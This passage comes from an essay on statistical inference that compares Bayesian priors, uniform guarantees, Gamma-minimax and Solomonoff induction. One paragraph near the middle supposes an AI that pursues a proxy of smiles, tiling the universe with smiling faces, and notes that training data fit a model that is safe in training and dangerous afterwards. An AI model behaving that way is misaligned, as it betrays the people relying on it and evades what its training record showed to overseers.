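One argument for priors is coherence. Suppose someone will pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets makes 0.20 whatever the weather. Such a set of bets is called a "Dutch book". A person who must take either side of any bet at their stated odds can avoid a Dutch book only if those odds obey the laws of probability.

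Steinhardt (2014), in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, is not persuaded by this. He argues that a trader whose program is about to make thousands of dollars would not delay it to check that no subset of the trades loses money, and that a learner should also care more about matching reality than about internal consistency. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, replied in the comments that a method which inherently produces Dutch books cannot be the right principle of reasoning, and that some of its answers must be wrong even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge.

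Yudkowsky and Steinhardt disagree about what a theory of inference is for. Yudkowsky regards Bayesian reasoning as a background theory that should explain why any successful method works, including frequentist ones. Steinhardt wants methods that people can run, and gives the example of recovering a vector with few non-zero entries from linear measurements. When the measurements are random, a standard penalised least-squares method recovers the vector exactly with very high probability, whereas the Bayesian calculation is intractable. Yudkowsky replies that the Bayesian calculation would also succeed with unlimited computing power, so the example is not evidence against the theory behind it. The example is decisive only for someone who thinks a theory of inference must take limits on computing power into account.

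Coherence also does little to help a learner choose a prior. The uniform prior over all functions is coherent, but a learner who uses it learns nothing about unseen inputs.

A more practical argument for priors is that they let a learner use what it knows. Knowing the threshold to within 0.001 cut the average error by a factor of 20 at n = 100, and a uniform bound over the whole interval can't reflect that. But a learner rarely knows enough to specify a complete distribution. In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, an online dialogue, one participant tries to choose a vague prior over functions by giving a neural network random weights. Making the network infinitely wide or deep would avoid an arbitrary choice of size, but an infinitely wide network has no internal features, and an infinitely deep one gives outputs that do not depend on the input. Any finite size is a substantive assumption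 that the user may not understand.

An average can also show how hard realistic problems are better than the worst case does. In the biased-coin problem, the average excess risk falls faster than the worst-case excess risk because a uniform prior makes biases close to 1/2 rare. But if the learner's problems come from a competitor, or from a process that tends to produce biases close to 1/2, the average may describe problems the learner will seldom meet.

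### Wald's complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem provides a more technical argument for priors. Call a rule admissible if no other rule has a risk at least as low at every θ and strictly lower at some θ. Suppose that Θ is finite, learners may randomise, and the set of achievable risk vectors is closed and bounded. Then:

- every admissible rule has the smallest possible average risk under some prior;
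- for any rule at all, some such Bayes rule has a risk at least as low at every θ.

The proof reuses the separating hyperplane from the minimax theorem. The admissible rule's risks are the coordinates of a point. No achievable point is lower in every coordinate, so a hyperplane separates the achievable points from the region below this one, and its coefficients give the prior as before. For the second part, we can replace any rule with an admissible one that is at least as good everywhere, which exists because the set of achievable points is closed and bounded.

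When the parameter can take infinitely many values, the theorem must also allow limits of Bayes rules or priors with infinite total mass. For example, using a single observation X to estimate the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian is admissible, but no prior with total mass 1 makes it the best rule.

A commenter on *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* concludes that if a frequentist procedure is as good as possible, some prior must correspond to it. That is right, apart from the limits just mentioned, but it does not determine which prior to use. In the earlier Gaussian problem, the rule cX has expected excess c² + (1 − c)²θ². Always predicting 0 is a Bayes rule for a prior that puts all its mass on θ = 0, and it is admissible because any other rule does worse at θ = 0. At θ = 4, however, its excess is 16, while the rule 1.01X, which is inadmissible because X beats it everywhere, has an excess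 of only 1.02.

Steinhardt makes this point by calling Bayes rules local optima, and would rather have a rule close to the global optimum than a poor local optimum. Yudkowsky admitted that he understood this theorem less well than the other standard arguments for Bayes, but still thought it showed something intrinsically wrong with non-Bayesian rules. In the example, the fault in 1.01X is real but makes it only about 2 per cent worse, and a badly chosen prior can do far more harm.

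### The case for a uniform guarantee

A uniform guarantee is attractive mainly because there is no prior to defend. Steinhardt's favourite example is a gambler who sees other people's bets before each horse race. By weighting those bets suitably, the gambler does almost as well as whichever bettor turns out to be best. This holds even if an adversary picks the winners, so it requires no probability distribution over races. For N other bettors, T races and losses between 0 and 1, a standard bound on the total excess loss is √(½ · T · ln N). With a billion bettors, the bound is 0.10 per race after 1,000 races and 0.01 after 100,000.

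But the guarantee compares the gambler only with the advisers, who may all be bad. The theory doesn't determine which advisers to consult, just as a complexity bound doesn't determine which class of classifiers to use. Ebtekar and colleagues give a simple proof for classifiers. Reversing every classifier's answer on a fixed set of inputs leaves the VC dimension unchanged, because it only relabels the achievable patterns. A class of sensible classifiers and a scrambled version of it therefore have the same uniform bound on the gap, and one needs knowledge of the problem to choose between them.

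Steinhardt thinks frequentist assumptions are easier to state. The frequentist assumes that at least one model in the class predicts well, and promises to do nearly as well as that model. The Bayesian assumes that the data come from the prior, and promises to do at least as well as any other method. Since the Bayesian assumption rarely holds and Bayesian methods often work anyway, Steinhardt suspects that their success depends on some other, unstated assumption. Under logarithmic loss, the earlier bound nρ + ln(1/π(N)) gives one such assumption, that the prior puts enough weight on distributions close to the truth. A Bayesian who relies on that bound makes much the same kind of promise as the frequentist.

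Uniform guarantees also hold when the learner's prior is wrong. In the Gaussian problem, predicting X gives such a guarantee, but when the prior is right, its average excess is twice that of predicting X/2. Uniform guarantees hold only over the set Θ, and most of the bounds above also require new examples to come from the same distribution as the training examples.

Yudkowsky argued this last point with an imagined AI system that has always produced smiles by making people happy. Once it is capable enough, it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces instead, which its good record did not predict. Steinhardt sketched a learner that can ask its programmers for guidance for a small penalty, and added that without assumptions nobody can rule out such a change. On this view, a Bayesian only gives the bad outcome a low prior probability, which doesn't solve the problem either. Ebtekar and colleagues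 describe the same ambiguity as a no-free-lunch problem, because training on safe responses is as consistent with "safe during training, dangerous afterwards" as it is with remaining safe.

### Guarding against a set of priors

A learner can compromise by specifying a set of priors Γ and minimising the largest average risk over that set:

inf_A sup_{π in Γ} r(π, A).

Under the Γ-minimax criterion, which Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good proposed in the early 1950s, one chooses the procedure that minimises the largest average risk over a set Γ of priors. The minimum is the Bayes risk if Γ contains a single prior, and the minimax risk if Γ contains every prior, including the point masses.

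The Gaussian problem has an exact answer between these extremes. Let Γ contain every prior under which E[θ²] ≤ τ². The average excess of cX is c² + (1 − c)²E[θ²], so its largest value over Γ is c² + (1 − c)²τ². This is smallest when c = τ²/(1 + τ²), where it equals τ²/(1 + τ²). That is also the Bayes risk under a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ², which belongs to Γ, so no rule can have a smaller worst-case average excess over Γ.

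| Priors in Γ | Best rule | Largest average excess | Excess at θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal only | X/2 | 0.50 | 4.25 |
| Mean of θ² at most 1 | X/2 | 0.50 | 4.25 |
| Mean of θ² at most 4 | 0.8X | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| Mean of θ² at most 16 | 0.94X | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| All priors | X | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two rows show that part of the Bayesian guarantee, the average of 0.50, holds for any prior with the right mean square, whatever its shape.

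Another common choice of Γ starts from one prior π₀ and allows a fraction η of it to be replaced by anything. The largest average risk of a rule is then

(1 − η) · r(π₀, A) + η · sup_θ r(θ, A),

a weighted mixture of its average and worst-case risks. Take the earlier pair of rules with average risks of 0.12 and 0.20 and worst-case risks of 0.30 and 0.20. The first scores 0.12 + 0.18η and the second always scores 0.20, so the first is better as long as η is below 0.44. Someone who is fairly confident in π₀ can make this choice without settling the exact value of η.

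The learner still has to choose Γ, and the answer can be sensitive to that choice. In the Gaussian problem, any positive η rules out X/2, because that rule's worst-case excess is infinite. A limit on the mean square gives a more useful answer. Many practising Bayesians do something similar informally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe a "pragmatic" approach that accepts the model but chooses the weights within it for convenience or good worst-case behaviour.

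### A prior that favours short programs

Ebtekar and colleagues look for a prior suitable for every problem, and argue that it can't ultimately come from experience. If each past problem is itself an input, and its complete solution is the label, then the counting proof applies to the sequence of problems, and past solutions give no information about the next one. In their toy model of evolution, each creature computes one function from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs, and survives a day only if its answer is right. If the first population is uniform over all functions, creatures that survive three days still have only a 1 in 19 chance of surviving the fourth.

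They start from Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a Bayesian mixture over all computer programs. A program of ℓ bits gets a prior weight of about 2^(−ℓ). By the earlier argument for mixtures under logarithmic loss, the mixture's total loss exceeds that program's by at most about ℓ bits on every sequence. For a 200-bit program and 10,000 symbols, this is at most about 0.02 bits per symbol. Steinhardt describes a frequentist version that has a similar guarantee for other losses and reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating when the loss is logarithmic.

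The length of a program depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure length relative to everything the learner can already look up. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but "Text of Hamlet" is enough for someone who has a copy. Let q be a store of all available information, and let M_q(x) be the probability that a random program with access to q produces output beginning with the sequence x. For a rival predictor with code p, define

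I_q(p : x) = log₂[M_{p,q}(x) / M_q(x)],

which measures how much access to p would improve the prediction of x. Their bound is

loss of M_q on x − loss of the rival on x ≤ I_q(p : x) + c,

where c depends only on the reference computer. The proof is short. A learner with access to p can run the rival, so M_{p,q}(x) is at least a constant times the probability that the rival gives to x. Dividing both by M_q(x) and taking logarithms gives the result.

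A rival can therefore do much better only if its code contains information about the data that is missing from q. The test answers would be such information, but an endless supply of random bits would not, even though it makes the code infinitely long. A second theorem shows that a short program cannot be expected to generate a rival with much of this information, so the designer of a better predictor would need a source outside q. This guarantee holds for every sequence, even though the method is Bayesian.

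Ebtekar and colleagues also show that, if the data come from a computable source, the expected excess over every predictor is at most roughly the number of bits needed to describe that source given q. This bound depends on the parameter, and its average over a prior is finite only if the mean description length under that prior is finite.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, but Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that leading AI systems roughly approximate it. They cite a proof that wide neural networks devote disproportionately large regions of their parameter space to functions that narrower networks can also compute, and experiments in which networks trained on the output of random programs learned to predict new sequences. They call this evidence preliminary. A narrow network is not the same as a short program, and they leave open whether neural networks favour short programs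 in general, and what such a preference would imply for practical training methods.

The main objection is that one must still choose a language, now through the choice of reference computer. Any prior can be presented as a preference for short descriptions, by giving short codes to whatever it favours. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that, with a suitable reference computer, even Solomonoff's priors can distribute their weight arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed length. They answer that q can contain interpreters for every language the learner has access to, so switching to another language adds only the few bits needed to identify it. This makes the choice less important in practice, but the constant c still depends on the reference computer, and they rely on people agreeing to use a simple one.

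Wolpert had dismissed an earlier attempt to escape the no-free-lunch theorems in this way as assuming one more prior. Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that no predictor within the learner's reach will do much better than their prior, not that their prior will predict accurately. Like the gambler's guarantee, theirs is relative to a set of rivals, but this set is far larger than the gambler's set of advisers.
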